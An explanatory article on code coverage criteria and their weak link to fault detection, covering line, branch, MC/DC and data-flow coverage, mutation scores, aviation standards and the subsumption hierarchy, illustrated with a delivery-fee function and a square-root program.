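# Code coverage criteria and their weak link to fault detection

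## Test suites, faults and the idea of test adequacy

Code coverage measures how much of a program runs when its tests run. A tool records which lines, branches or conditions the tests execute and reports a percentage. Testing textbooks often recommend coverage as a sign of a good test suite, and American aviation rules require a strict form of it for the most critical flight software, as Inozemtseva and Holmes note in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014). The argument for coverage is that a test cannot find a mistake in code it never runs. Whether a suite that runs more of the code also finds more of the mistakes is an empirical question, and decades of experiments have given conflicting answers about how strong the connection is.

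Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. A test case specifies the input, the execution conditions and the expected outcome for one such run. A test suite is a set of test cases. Both definitions come from the *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, a reference handbook for software engineers. Research papers often use "test set" for a suite and "bug" for a fault.

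### A function with one fault

Suppose a shop charges 5 for delivery, and waives the charge for members and for orders of 50 or more. A programmer might write:

```
def fee(total, member):
    f = 5
    if total >= 50 or member:
        f = 0
    return f
```

Totals are whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a customer either is a member or is not, so the function has 200 possible inputs. Now suppose the programmer types `total > 50` by mistake. A non-member whose order comes to exactly 50 pays 5 and should pay nothing. On the other 199 inputs the two versions agree. Here are four tests:

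| Test | Input | Expected | Correct version returns | Faulty version returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | (60, non-member) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T2 | (20, non-member) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| T3 | (20, member) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T4 | (50, non-member) | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A developer with only T1, T2 and T3 would see every test pass on the faulty version. T4 is the one that fails.

The mistyped comparison is a fault, a mistake in the code. The wrong charge is a failure, a wrong result that the fault produces on some input. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) also define an error as a wrong state inside the running system, which may or may not reach the output. They call a fault dormant as long as it causes no error. With a total of 60, the fault in `fee` is dormant, since 60 passes either comparison. With a total of 50 for a member, the fault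 becomes active because the comparison is false when it should be true. But the function still returns the correct 0, because membership waives the charge. A test on that input would run the faulty line, get a wrong intermediate value, and pass.

Faults are also harder to pin down than failures. A programmer could repair `fee` by restoring `>=` or by keeping `>` and changing 50 to 49, so it is not obvious which character was the mistake. For this reason, the *SWEBOK Guide* offers failure-causing inputs, the inputs on which a failure appears, as an alternative to faults. `fee` has exactly one such input, (50, non-member), whichever repair the programmer prefers.

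### Test oracles

The values in the table's "expected" column come from a test oracle, which is whatever is used to judge whether an observed result is right. The oracle can be a person, a formal specification or an older version of the program. In everyday unit testing it is usually an assertion, a line of test code such as `assert fee(50, False) == 0`.

William Howden introduced the term "oracle" in 1978, according to Barr, Harman and colleagues in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They define an oracle *D* as a partial function from what the tester did and observed to true or false. It is partial because an oracle may have no verdict on some behaviour. They compare it with a ground truth *G*, an imaginary oracle that is always right and that nobody has except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct (*D(a)* implies *G(a)*) and complete if it accepts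 everything correct (*G(a)* implies *D(a)*). In general, no oracle is both. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls it a "miss" when an unsound oracle accepts a wrong result, and a "false alarm" when an incomplete one rejects a correct result.

A tester can easily make both mistakes at once. If the tester writing T4 had run the faulty program, seen a 5, and copied it in as the expected value, the faulty version would pass T4 and the correct one would fail.

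T1, T2 and T3 have good oracles, but the faulty version still passes all three because none of them supplies the failure-causing input. A suite can therefore miss a fault because it lacks either the right input or the right check.

### Adequacy criteria

A tester could run `fee` on all 200 of its inputs. But a function of two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ inputs, and testing them all at a billion tests a second would take almost 585 years. Testers therefore choose a few inputs, and they need a rule for deciding when they have chosen enough.

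An adequacy criterion lists test goals, such as running every statement at least once, and a suite is adequate when it meets them all. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, express a criterion as a function *C(p, s, t)* of a program *p*, its specification *s* and a test set *t*. If *C* returns true or false, it works as a stopping rule. If it returns a number between 0 and 1, it works as a measurement. A measurement *M* becomes a stopping rule when a team picks a threshold *r*, such as 80 percent coverage, and accepts any suite with *M(p, s, t)* ≥ *r*.

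Coverage is usually measured as the share of goals a test suite meets, so a suite that meets 85 out of 100 goals has 85 percent coverage. Some goals are impossible to meet, such as running a statement that no input can reach, and there is no sure way to tell which ones. For some programs, a criterion that required every goal to be met would therefore reject every suite. Pezzè and Young (2007), who use the 85 percent example in their teaching slides, present the percentage as a way around this problem.

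Code coverage takes its goals from the program, though goals can also come from the specification. Zhu and colleagues note that somebody still has to check the outputs against the specification, but the adequacy measurement does not depend on the result of that check.

The first theorists of adequacy wanted much more than a percentage. Edsger Dijkstra had remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs "but never their absence". Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that under the right conditions testing can show their absence after all. As Zhu and colleagues summarise them, the conditions are two properties of the criterion:

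- Reliability: if the program passes one adequate suite, it passes every adequate suite.
- Validity: if the program is faulty, at least one adequate suite reveals it.

If a criterion is both reliable and valid, passing one adequate suite proves that the program has no faults. If the program did contain a fault, validity would mean that some other adequate suite fails. Reliability rules this out, because once one adequate suite passes, all of them must.

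It is hard to find a criterion that is both reliable and valid. For the faulty `fee`, the criterion "at least one member and one non-member" is valid, since an adequate suite exists that exposes the fault. It is not reliable, because T2 and T3 together satisfy it and pass, while T3 and T4 together satisfy it and fail. The criterion "only totals that are multiples of 20" is reliable but not valid, because no adequate suite tries a total of 50 and so every adequate suite passes. Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand pointed out in 1980 that every criterion has at least one of the two properties for any given program. If a criterion is not valid, no adequate suite reveals a fault, so all adequate suites give the same result and the criterion is reliable.

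Trying all 200 inputs has both properties for `fee`, but Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion has both for programs in general. Goodenough and Gerhart had already given examples in which testing every statement, or even every path through a program, does not make a test reliable. Research then moved from ideal criteria to practical approximations, which include the coverage criteria in use today. Two decades later, Zhu and colleagues wrote that the exact relationship between any particular criterion and the correctness of the tested software was still unclear.

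### Measuring what a suite can find

The natural measure of a test suite's effectiveness is the share of a program's faults that it detects. Nobody can compute this share, because nobody knows how many faults remain in a program. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the reason developers and researchers use proxies such as coverage. Experiments that evaluate coverage need a different measure, so experimenters use faults they already know about, either because they planted them or because someone had found and fixed them.

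A planted fault is a mutant: a copy of the program with one small deliberate change, such as a different comparison operator or a deleted statement. A suite kills, or detects, a mutant if it fails when run on it. The mutation score is the number of mutants killed divided by the number that a suite could possibly kill. Four mutants of the correct `fee` show how this works:

| Change | Killed by |
|---|---|
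| `>=` becomes `>` | T4 |
| `or` becomes `and` | T1, T3, T4 |
| delete `f = 0` (leaving the `if` empty) | T1, T3, T4 |
| `>= 50` becomes `> 49` | no possible test |

The last of these behaves exactly like the original on whole numbers, so it is an equivalent mutant and does not count toward the score. T1, T2 and T3 kill two of the remaining three, for a score of 67 percent, and adding T4 raises the score to 100 percent. The first mutant is the faulty version itself. If the tool had not changed the comparison operator, T1, T2 and T3 would have scored 100 percent without T4, so the score depends a good deal on which changes the tool makes.

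A mutation score also depends on which mutants are judged equivalent. No algorithm can decide this in general, and checking by hand is slow. Inozemtseva and Holmes took a common shortcut and treated every mutant that the developers' full suite failed to kill as equivalent. This removed between 0.4 and 35 percent of the mutants in their five Java programs. Some of those mutants could presumably have been killed by tests the developers never wrote, so removing them would hide gaps in the developers' suite.

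In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined whether mutants resemble programmers' mistakes by looking for a coupling between the two. A fault is coupled to a set of mutants if a test that detects all of the mutants also detects the fault. They found such coupling for 73 percent of 357 real faults. Another 10 percent would need new or stronger kinds of mutation, and they attributed the remaining 17 percent to an inherent limit of the method. This is decent support for using mutation score as a stand-in for real fault detection, though more than a quarter of the faults were not coupled to the usual mutants.

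In the same study, the researchers collected real faults by searching the histories of five open-source Java programs for commits that a developer had marked as a bug fix. This gave 1,179 candidate pairs of before and after versions, of which 836 compiled. In 437, at least one test passed on the repaired version and failed on the earlier one because of the fault. The researchers then separated each fix by hand from unrelated changes, such as new features, and kept 357. For each fault they built pairs of suites that differ in a single test, where one suite passes on the faulty version and the other fails. For `fee`, the suite T1 to T3 and the suite T1 to T4 make such a pair. A suite detects the fault if it fails on the faulty version and passes on the repaired one.

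Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) released *Defects4J*, a public benchmark of 357 real faults from five programs. For each fault, it includes the faulty and repaired versions of the program and a test suite that exposes the fault. The current release, version 3.0.1, contains 854 faults from 17 Java projects.

The real faults used in studies are a selected sample. Somebody noticed each one, fixed it, and wrote a test that reproduces it. About 70 percent of the original candidates were dropped, and faults that nobody has found yet were never candidates. Mutants avoid that selection and are plentiful (the 2014 study had 230,000 of them and 357 real faults), but they are artificial. Mutation score remains in everyday use. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) reports it alongside line and branch coverage for the code of ten AI agents. *Ockhamareto* (2026), a method for training a language model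 to write unit tests, gives it 80 percent of the weight in the reward for a suite's quality.

### Test suites as rewards

AI developers also use test suites to train models that write programs. A suite runs on each program the model writes, and the pass or fail result becomes the reward that makes similar programs more or less likely in future. A suite used this way is a reward suite, a term that appears in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). When a suite passes an incorrect program, training reinforces the mistake, as *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains. Nobody checks the suite's verdicts case by case. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists training sets of 27,000 to 87,000 coding problems, each with its own tests. Developers need some way to assess all these suites, and coverage is an easy measure to use because a tool can compute it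 for every problem without a human reading any of the tests. In KodCode, a synthetic training set of about 48,000 problems, the tests must reach 100 percent branch coverage on the supplied solutions, which *CodeScaler* (2026) describes as only a proxy for test quality.

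## How line, branch and condition coverage are computed

A tool computes a coverage percentage by recording what runs when the program is executed (the numerator) and analyzing the code to determine what could have run (the denominator).

### Recording what ran

In the older design of coverage.py, a coverage tool for Python, the interpreter calls a small function for every line it executes, and the function records the file and line number. These calls can make a program very slow. Python 3.12 added a faster monitoring interface, which lets coverage.py turn off the notification for a line once that line has run. To measure branches, coverage.py records pairs of line numbers, each showing that execution went from the first line to the second.

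Other tools instrument the program, which means they insert probes, extra instructions that record when execution reaches them. *Control Flow Analysis for Java Methods* (Hoffmann, 2011) explains where the Java tool JaCoCo puts its probes. JaCoCo treats a method as a control-flow graph, whose nodes are instructions and whose edges are the possible steps from one instruction to the next. A probe on every edge would make the compiled files several times larger, so JaCoCo probes only a few edges and infers whether execution followed the others.

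Hoffmann's example is a method that calls `a`, then calls either `b` or `c` depending on a condition, and finally calls `d`. Three probes are enough: one between `b` and `d`, one between `c` and `d`, and one at the exit. If execution passes the probe between `b` and `d`, then `b` must have run, and so must `a` and the condition, because they are the only way to reach `b`. Adding probes this way makes compiled files about 30 percent larger and typically slows programs by less than 10 percent.

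The inference can be wrong when a call throws an exception, because execution leaves the method before it reaches the next probe. JaCoCo counts the instructions since the last probe as missed, even though some of them ran. To reduce this error, it adds a probe before any line that contains a method call.

Each JaCoCo probe sets one entry in a list to true. The list shows that an instruction ran at least once, but not how often or with what values. Some other tools insert counters instead, but the coverage percentage still depends only on whether each count is above zero.

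### Choosing the denominator

Coverage.py gets its list of executable lines from the compiled Python file and leaves out docstrings, which are descriptions for human readers. Its *FAQ and other help* describes a program with 1,514 statements, 901 of which never ran. The program's line coverage is (1514 − 901) / 1514, or about 40.5 percent. The delivery-charge function `fee` has five statements, including the `def` line that names it. Python executes the `def` line when it loads the file, so `fee` has 20 percent line coverage before any test calls it.

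When branch measurement is on, coverage.py combines lines and branches into one percentage. In another example from the FAQ, the tests run 9 of 114 statements and take 5 of 16 branches, for a total of 14 out of 130, or 11 percent. Calculated separately, coverage would be 8 percent for lines and 31 percent for branches. T1, the non-member with an order of 60, runs all five statements of `fee` but takes only one of the two branches out of the `if`. Coverage.py would report 100 percent for T1 without branch measurement and 86 percent with it.

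Dead code, which no input can reach, still counts in the denominator. If 10 lines of a 100-line file are dead, no test suite can cover more than 90 percent of it. If a programmer deletes those lines, or adds a comment telling coverage.py to ignore them, the same tests may reach 100 percent. The same comment can also exclude live code that nobody has tested, which raises the percentage without any new tests.

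Impossible branches cause a similar problem. Coverage.py detects that the condition in `while True:` can never be false, so it does not require a second outcome. It cannot detect that a loop with a limit of 999,999,999 always stops early, so the programmer has to mark that loop by hand. According to Coverage.py's *Branch coverage measurement*, excluding one side of an `if` also removes the `if` from the branch count, since only one destination remains.

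A team must also decide which code to count, such as the whole project or only the changed lines. Suppose a project has 10,000 executable lines and its tests run 8,000 of them. A programmer then adds 100 lines, of which the tests run 20. Coverage of the whole project falls from 80 to 79.4 percent, while coverage of the changed lines is 20 percent.

### From lines to conditions

Line coverage is the share of executable lines that a suite runs. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the suite produces. A decision is a whole true-or-false expression, such as `total >= 50 or member`. Stricter criteria also include requirements for conditions, the parts of a decision that contain no `and`, `or` or `not`. The conditions in `fee` are `total >= 50` and `member`.

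*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for aviation software developers, compares the criteria on the decision *A or B*. In the table, TF means a test in which *A* is true and *B* is false.

| Criterion | Goal | Fewest tests for *n* conditions (*n* ≥ 2) | Tests for *A or B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Run every executable line | 1, or 2 if there is an `else` | TF |
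| Branch | Make each decision true and false | 2 | TF, FF |
| Condition | Make each condition true and false | 2 | TF, FT |
| Condition/decision | Do both of the above | 2 | TT, FF |
| Modified condition/decision (MC/DC) | Also show that each condition changes the outcome on its own | *n* + 1 | TF, FT, FF |
| Multiple-condition | Try every combination of conditions | up to 2ⁿ | TT, TF, FT, FF |

Two tests can satisfy branch, condition or condition/decision coverage of *A or B*, but each pair leaves something untested. TF and FF satisfy branch coverage, but would give the same results if the programmer had written just *A*. TF and FT satisfy condition coverage even though the decision is true both times. TT and FF satisfy condition/decision coverage, but give the same results for *A or B*, *A and B*, *A* alone and *B* alone.

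The three MC/DC tests distinguish all four of those expressions. TF and FF differ only in *A* but give different outcomes, so *A* must affect the outcome. FT and FF show the same for *B*. But these tests would not detect a mistaken "exclusive or", which differs from *or* only when both conditions are true. Multiple-condition coverage includes that case.

Tools differ in what they count as a branch. In a Java version of `fee`, OpenClover's *branch coverage* would have two goals, because it checks whether the whole decision has been both true and false. JaCoCo would have four, because it computes its *Coverage Counters* from the compiled code, where each condition normally becomes a separate jump with two outcomes. Together, T1 and T2 would score 100 percent in OpenClover and 75 percent in JaCoCo.

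In `fee`, T1 (60, non-member) is the TF test, T2 (20, non-member) is FF and T3 (20, member) is FT. The remaining combination, TT, needs a new test, T5 (60, member). Python checks `member` only when `total >= 50` is false, so the function has three paths. The table gives each suite's coverage by the definitions above. The MC/DC column shows the share of conditions whose effect the tests demonstrate.

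| Suite | Line | Branch | MC/DC | Multiple-condition | Paths | Result on the faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 1 of 3 | passes |
| T1, T2 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 2 of 3 | passes |
| T1, T2, T3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 3 of 3 | passes |
| T1, T2, T3, T5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 | passes |
| T1, T2, T3, T4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 3 of 3 | T4 fails |

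The faulty version, which has `>` in place of `>=`, passes T1, T2 and T3, even though together they reach 100% coverage on every criterion. Adding T4 (50, non-member) exposes the fault without changing any coverage figure. Run alone on the faulty version, T4 still exposes the fault, although it covers only four of the five statements and one of the two branches.

This is because these criteria treat a condition as simply true or false. Orders of 60 and 50 both make `total >= 50` true, so testing 50 after 60 adds no coverage. Hayhurst and colleagues warn about this with the example of a program that should react when altitude is greater than 2,500. Tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy MC/DC, but they would also pass with any other threshold between those two numbers. The tutorial recommends testing just below the threshold, at it, and just above it. For `fee`, that means orders of 49, 50 and 51,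 which would include T4.

### Short-circuit evaluation and masking

Short-circuit evaluation, such as skipping `member` when the total already decides the result, can make coverage differ between a truth table and a running program. In the truth table, T1 and T3 make each condition both true and false. The running program skips `member` in T1 and evaluates it as true in T3, so a tool that records actual evaluations also requires T2, in which `member` is false. For a plain *or*, condition coverage then requires the same three tests as MC/DC.

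Condition coverage and MC/DC can differ in longer decisions, because the program may evaluate a condition that has no effect on the result. Kvalsvik (2025), in *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection*, gives the example (*x*₁ or *x*₂) and (*x*₃ or *x*₄) and *x*₅, with only *x*₂ and *x*₅ true. The program evaluates *x*₁ as false, *x*₂ as true, and *x*₃ and *x*₄ as false, then skips *x*₅. Condition coverage counts all four outcomes. But because *x*₃ and *x*₄ are both false, the decision is false whatever the values of *x*₁ and *x*₂. The later conditions mask the earlier ones, so MC/DC counts only the outcomes of *x*₃ and *x*₄.

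Kvalsvik added this calculation to version 14 of the widely used GCC compiler, released in 2024. The compiler works out in advance which conditions each outcome masks. The running program keeps two rows of bits, one for conditions that came out true and one for conditions that came out false. Whenever it evaluates a condition, it clears the bits of any conditions that the outcome masks and then sets the bit for that outcome. At the end of the decision, it adds the bits that are still set to a permanent record. The decision has full MC/DC once every bit in both rows of that record is set.

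Unique-cause MC/DC, the older form, requires a pair of tests that differ in only one condition. Masking MC/DC lets other conditions change too, as long as they cannot affect the outcome. Hayhurst and colleagues illustrate this with (*A* or *B*) and (*C* or *D*), which is true for FTFT and false for TFFF. *A*, *B* and *D* all change between the two tests, but *A or B* is true in both, so the different outcome must come from *D*. The pair therefore counts as evidence that *D* affects the outcome under masking MC/DC but not under unique-cause MC/DC.

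Masking MC/DC can therefore need fewer tests. For a decision with *n* conditions, Kvalsvik gives the minimum as *n* + 1 tests for unique-cause MC/DC and 2√*n*, rounded up, for masking MC/DC. For example, the four tests FFTF, FTFT, TFFF and TFTF satisfy masking MC/DC for (*A* or *B*) and (*C* or *D*), while unique-cause needs at least five. The difference depends on the structure of the decision. If *or* joins all *n* conditions, both definitions require *n* + 1 tests.

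Some decisions cannot satisfy unique-cause MC/DC. Under the aviation standard DO-178B, each *A* in (*A* and *B*) or (*A* and *C*) is a separate condition, but neither can change without the other. Such decisions can satisfy masking MC/DC, which Hayhurst and colleagues consider equally able to detect errors. MathWorks, which sells a coverage tool, notes in its documentation that the standard's supporting guidance accepts masking.

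Whether a set of tests satisfies MC/DC also depends on how the code is laid out. A programmer could rewrite `fee` to compute `free = total >= 50 or member` on one line and test `if free:` on the next. A tool that looks for decisions only at branch points would then find a single condition, `free`, and T1 and T2 would be enough for MC/DC. DO-178B counts every Boolean expression as a decision, including the one in the assignment, so it would still require T3. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) rejects the branch-point reading because it weakens the criterion, and cites the CAST-10 report in support. On one project, Rapita Systems, another tool vendor, found about 18,500 decisions under the branch-point reading and nearly 2,400 more when counting every Boolean expression.

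Even under the literal reading, splitting a decision can make MC/DC easier to satisfy. Hayhurst and colleagues compare (*B* or *C*) and *D*, written as one statement, with a version that first computes *B* or *C* and then combines the result with *D*. The tests TFT, FTF and FFT, which give the values of *B*, *C* and *D* in order, satisfy MC/DC for the two short statements but not for the long one, although both versions compute the same result.

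Compilers can also change the number of goals. Weiss and Schulz (2026), in *Object-to-Source Mapping under Optimization*, compiled a decision with two conditions, `(a == 0) && (b == 0)`. GCC 15.2 reported four condition outcomes to cover without optimisation but only two with it, because the optimiser merged the two comparisons into one. It gave no warning of the change. Two tests, one making both conditions true and one making the first false, would cover three of the four outcomes without optimisation and both outcomes with it. Clang 22.1 kept the two conditions separate because it adds its instrumentation before it optimises. For coverage that tools reconstruct from a record of the machine's jumps, Weiss and Schulz recommend reporting any goal the tool cannot trace back to the source as unresolved, so that the tool does not silently drop it from the denominator.

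### What aviation standards require

*Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) presents MC/DC as a response to the need for extensive testing of complex Boolean expressions in safety-critical software. Multiple-condition coverage, which tests every combination of condition values, is thorough but quickly becomes impractical. A decision with 36 independent conditions has about 69 billion combinations, which would take almost 22 years to run at 100 tests per second. Unique-cause MC/DC can cover such a decision with as few as 37 tests.

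Decisions with many conditions are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues report 20,256 Boolean expressions in the most critical software of five airborne systems from 1995. Of these, 81 percent had a single condition, for which branch coverage, MC/DC and multiple-condition coverage all require the same two tests. Only six expressions had more than 20 conditions.

DO-178B, published in 1992, assigns software a level according to how serious the consequences of a failure could be. Its coverage requirements rise with the level:

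| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Line, branch and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | Line and branch |
| C | Major | Line |
| D | Minor | None |

DO-178C replaced DO-178B in 2011 and kept these requirements. Neither standard is a regulation. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the American regulator, the FAA, calls DO-178C an acceptable way to show compliance, but not the only one. A developer who chooses it is expected to meet every objective for the software's level, which for level A includes MC/DC. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* describes an industry survey in which many developers considered MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant.

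In this system, coverage is a check on existing tests. Developers first write tests from the requirements, which state what the software should do, and confirm that every requirement has tests. Then they measure which code those tests ran. If some code did not run, a test may be missing, the requirements may be incomplete, or the program may contain an unintended function. Finding such functions was a main reason for including code coverage in the standard, since tests based on requirements aren't designed to run code that no requirement mentions.

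Any test a developer adds to fill a gap must also come from a requirement, not just from the code. Hayhurst and colleagues explain this rule by quoting official guidance that people who write tests from code tend to take the program's own output as the expected result. For example, a tester could copy the faulty version's charge of 5 into T4.

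## Data-flow criteria and the ordering of criteria by strength

Data-flow criteria require tests in which the program stores a value in a variable and later uses it. Line coverage is based on the idea that nobody should trust code that has never run. Rapps and Weyuker (1985) extend this idea in *Selecting Software Test Data Using Data Flow Information*, arguing that nobody should trust a computation whose result the program has never used.

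T1, the non-member with an order of 60, runs every line of `fee`, but `f = 0` overwrites the 5 before the function returns. If the programmer had typed `f = 6` on the first line, T1 would still pass. T2, the non-member with an order of 20, would fail because `fee` would return the value set on that line.

### Definitions, uses and the paths between them

Rapps and Weyuker sort the places where a variable occurs into three kinds:

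- A definition gives the variable a value, as `f = 5` does.
- A computation use, or c-use, outputs the value or computes another value from it, as `return f` does.
- A predicate use, or p-use, tests the value in a decision, as `if total >= 50 or member` does for `total` and `member`.

A path from a definition to a use is definition-clear if nothing along the way gives the variable a new value. A definition and a use form a definition-use pair if a definition-clear path connects them. Rapps and Weyuker attach each p-use to the edges that leave the decision, so a variable tested in the decision has one pair for the true outcome and another for the false.

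Counting the function call as the definition of `total` and `member`, `fee` has these pairs:

| Variable | Definition | Use | Tests that cover the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| `f` | `f = 5` | `return f` | T2 |
| `f` | `f = 0` | `return f` | T1, T3, T4 |
| `total`, `member` | the call | decision is true | T1, T3, T4 |
| `total`, `member` | the call | decision is false | T2 |

Three criteria follow from these definitions:

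- All-defs requires a definition-clear path from every definition to at least one of its uses.
- All-uses requires such a path from every definition to each use it can reach.
- All-du-paths requires every such path that doesn't repeat part of the program, although a path may end where it started.

T1 and T2 together satisfy all three for `fee`. All-uses and all-du-paths differ when there are several paths between a definition and a use. Suppose a program sets `y` in either branch of one `if`, runs a second `if` that doesn't change `y`, and then prints `y`. Two tests can satisfy all-uses, but all-du-paths needs four, one for each combination of branches.

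### A fault that branch coverage can miss

Rapps and Weyuker demonstrate the value of data flow with a faulty square-root program. In Python it would look like this:

```
def root(p, e):
    d, x, c = 1, 0, 2 * p
    if c >= 2:
        return "error"
    while d > e:
        d = d / 2
        t = c - (2 * x + d)
        if t >= 0:
            x = x + d
            c = 2 * (c - (2 * x + d))
        else:
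            c = 2 * c
    return x
```

The function should return the square root of `p` to within `e`, for any `p` where 0 ≤ `p` < 1. The fault is that the two lines under `if t >= 0` are in the wrong order, so the program computes `c` from the new value of `x` instead of the old one.

Two tests are enough for full branch coverage. With `p` = 1, the function returns the error message. With `p` = 0.2 and `e` = 0.25, the first iteration takes the `else` branch, the second takes the `if` branch, and the loop ends. The result is 0.25, which is within 0.25 of the true root, 0.447. Both tests pass because the program computes the wrong `c` in the last iteration and never uses it.

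All-defs rules out this suite because some test must use the value of `c` from the `if` branch, which takes another pass through the loop. With `p` = 0.5 and `e` = 0.125, the faulty program uses the wrong `c` and returns 0.5. The true root is 0.707, so the test fails. With `e` = 0.25, the program still uses the wrong `c` and returns 0.5, but the test passes because the result is within 0.25 of the true root. Covering the pair therefore makes it possible to detect the fault but doesn't guarantee it.

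All-defs also has a gap, because a suite can satisfy it without triggering the error message. All-uses requires both the error message and the extra pass.

### The subsumption hierarchy

Criterion A subsumes criterion B if every suite adequate for A is also adequate for B. Rapps and Weyuker, who call this relation inclusion, proved that their criteria form the order in this table. Each criterion also subsumes whatever the criteria to its right subsume, so all-paths subsumes all the others.

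| Criterion | Next weaker criteria that it subsumes |
|---|---|
| All-paths | All-du-paths |
| All-du-paths | All-uses |
| All-uses | All-p-uses/some-c-uses, as well as all-c-uses/some-p-uses |
| All-p-uses/some-c-uses | All-p-uses, as well as all-defs |
| All-c-uses/some-p-uses | All-defs |
| All-p-uses | All-edges |
| All-edges | All-nodes |

All-nodes is equivalent to line coverage. All-edges is branch coverage plus the unconditional edges, such as the step from `f = 0` to `return f`. All-p-uses requires every definition-use pair that ends in a decision. All-c-uses/some-p-uses requires every use in a computation, or at least one use in a decision if the definition has no computation uses. All-p-uses/some-c-uses requires every use in a decision, or at least one use in a computation if the definition has no decision uses. All-paths requires every route through the program, and a loop can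 make the number of routes infinite.

The table does not rank all-defs against all-edges, because neither subsumes the other. A suite for `root` can take every edge without using every definition, or the reverse.

The proof that all-p-uses subsumes all-edges assumes that every decision tests at least one variable and that some path leading to the decision gives that variable a value.

1. Suppose an edge leaves a decision that tests a variable *x*. Take a path to the edge that defines *x*, and find the last definition of *x* on it. The rest of the path is definition-clear, so this definition and the edge form a pair. All-p-uses requires a test that covers the pair, and that test must take the edge.
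2. Suppose an edge leaves a point where the program has no choice. Take any path from the start of the program to that edge and find the last decision on it. After leaving that decision in the right direction, the program has to continue to the edge. By the first case, some test leaves the decision in that direction, so it also takes the edge. If the path contains no decision, every test takes the edge.

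Full branch coverage does not guarantee all-p-uses coverage. The two tests that gave `root` full branch coverage never leave the loop with `d` still at its starting value of 1. All-p-uses requires a test that does, such as one with `e` = 1, where the loop doesn't run. Rapps and Weyuker point out that such a test might reveal another possible mistake, since the program never checks whether `e` is too large.

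### Paths that no input can take

The hierarchy assumes that a test could follow any path in the control-flow graph, but this is false in Rapps and Weyuker's own example. To satisfy all-defs for the square-root program, they propose a path that takes the `if` branch on both of the first two passes. No input follows that path in the faulty program. After the first pass, `c` is 4*p* − 3, so on the second pass `t` is 4*p* − 4.25, which is negative for every *p* below 1.

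In 1986 Weyuker proposed axioms for adequacy criteria, which Zhu and colleagues review in their survey. One axiom, applicability, requires every program to have an adequate suite. Under others, the empty suite is never adequate, adding tests to an adequate suite leaves it adequate, and a criterion must not always require every possible input. Critics replied that most criteria satisfy the axioms, so the axioms give little help in choosing between criteria. Applicability did have a practical effect, because the original data-flow criteria did not satisfy it.

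*An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria* (Frankl and Weyuker, 1988) gives the example of a loop that always runs five times. The graph contains paths that go round the loop zero, one or two times, but no test can follow them. Such infeasible paths are common. Zhu and colleagues report that when Weyuker later measured two groups of programs, an average of 49 percent of the paths required by all-du-paths were infeasible in one group and 56 percent in the other.

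Frankl and Weyuker's solution requires only the pairs and paths that some input can exercise. They mark these feasible versions with an asterisk, as in all-uses*. With these versions, every program has an adequate suite, but no algorithm can always determine whether a given suite is adequate, because none can always determine whether an uncovered pair is feasible.

The change also removes some relations from the hierarchy. All-paths* still subsumes all the others, all-edges* still subsumes all-nodes*, and all-uses* still subsumes all-defs* and all-p-uses*. But all-du-paths* no longer subsumes all-uses*, and neither of them subsumes all-edges* or even all-nodes*.

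All-du-paths* can miss whole blocks of code. Frankl and Weyuker show this with a program that reads `x` and `y`, prints "hello" twice in a loop, and then branches on whether `y` is negative, with one branch using `x`. Every run repeats the loop before it reaches that branch, but all-du-paths requires only paths that don't repeat the loop. The only such path to the use of `x` skips the loop entirely. No run can do that, so all-du-paths* drops the path. A single test with a negative `y` then satisfies the criterion without running the branch that uses `x`. Weyuker later added an axiom that an adequate suite must run every statement that can run, and all-du-paths* violates it.

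All-uses* fails to subsume all-edges* for a different reason. Suppose a program tests a variable `y`, but the only line that gives `y` a value can never run. No feasible definition-use pair ends at that decision, so a suite can satisfy all-uses* while taking only one of the two branches. Frankl and Weyuker proved that all-p-uses* does subsume all-edges* if, for every tested variable and every feasible edge leaving the decision, some feasible path defines the variable before taking the edge. No algorithm can check this condition for all programs, so Frankl and Weyuker suggest the simpler check of whether every path in the graph defines each variable before using it. If a program fails this check, the tester should measure branch coverage separately.

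### Why a stronger criterion can find fewer faults

MC/DC subsumes branch coverage, which subsumes line coverage. T1, T2 and T3 satisfy MC/DC for the correct `fee` but miss the mistyped comparison. T4, the non-member with an order of exactly 50, detects it by itself. On the correct version, T4 achieves 100 percent line coverage and 0 percent MC/DC.

This does not contradict subsumption, which means only that any suite satisfying MC/DC also satisfies line coverage. Zhu and colleagues write that the relation compares criteria in their own terms and does not measure their ability to expose faults.

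Even if T4 is a lucky choice, subsumption doesn't guarantee that suites for the stronger criterion do better on average, as Frankl and Weyuker (1993) proved in *A formal analysis of the fault-detecting ability of testing methods*. They treat a criterion as a list of subdomains, which are sets of inputs that each meet one goal. For line coverage, the subdomain of a statement is the set of inputs that run it.

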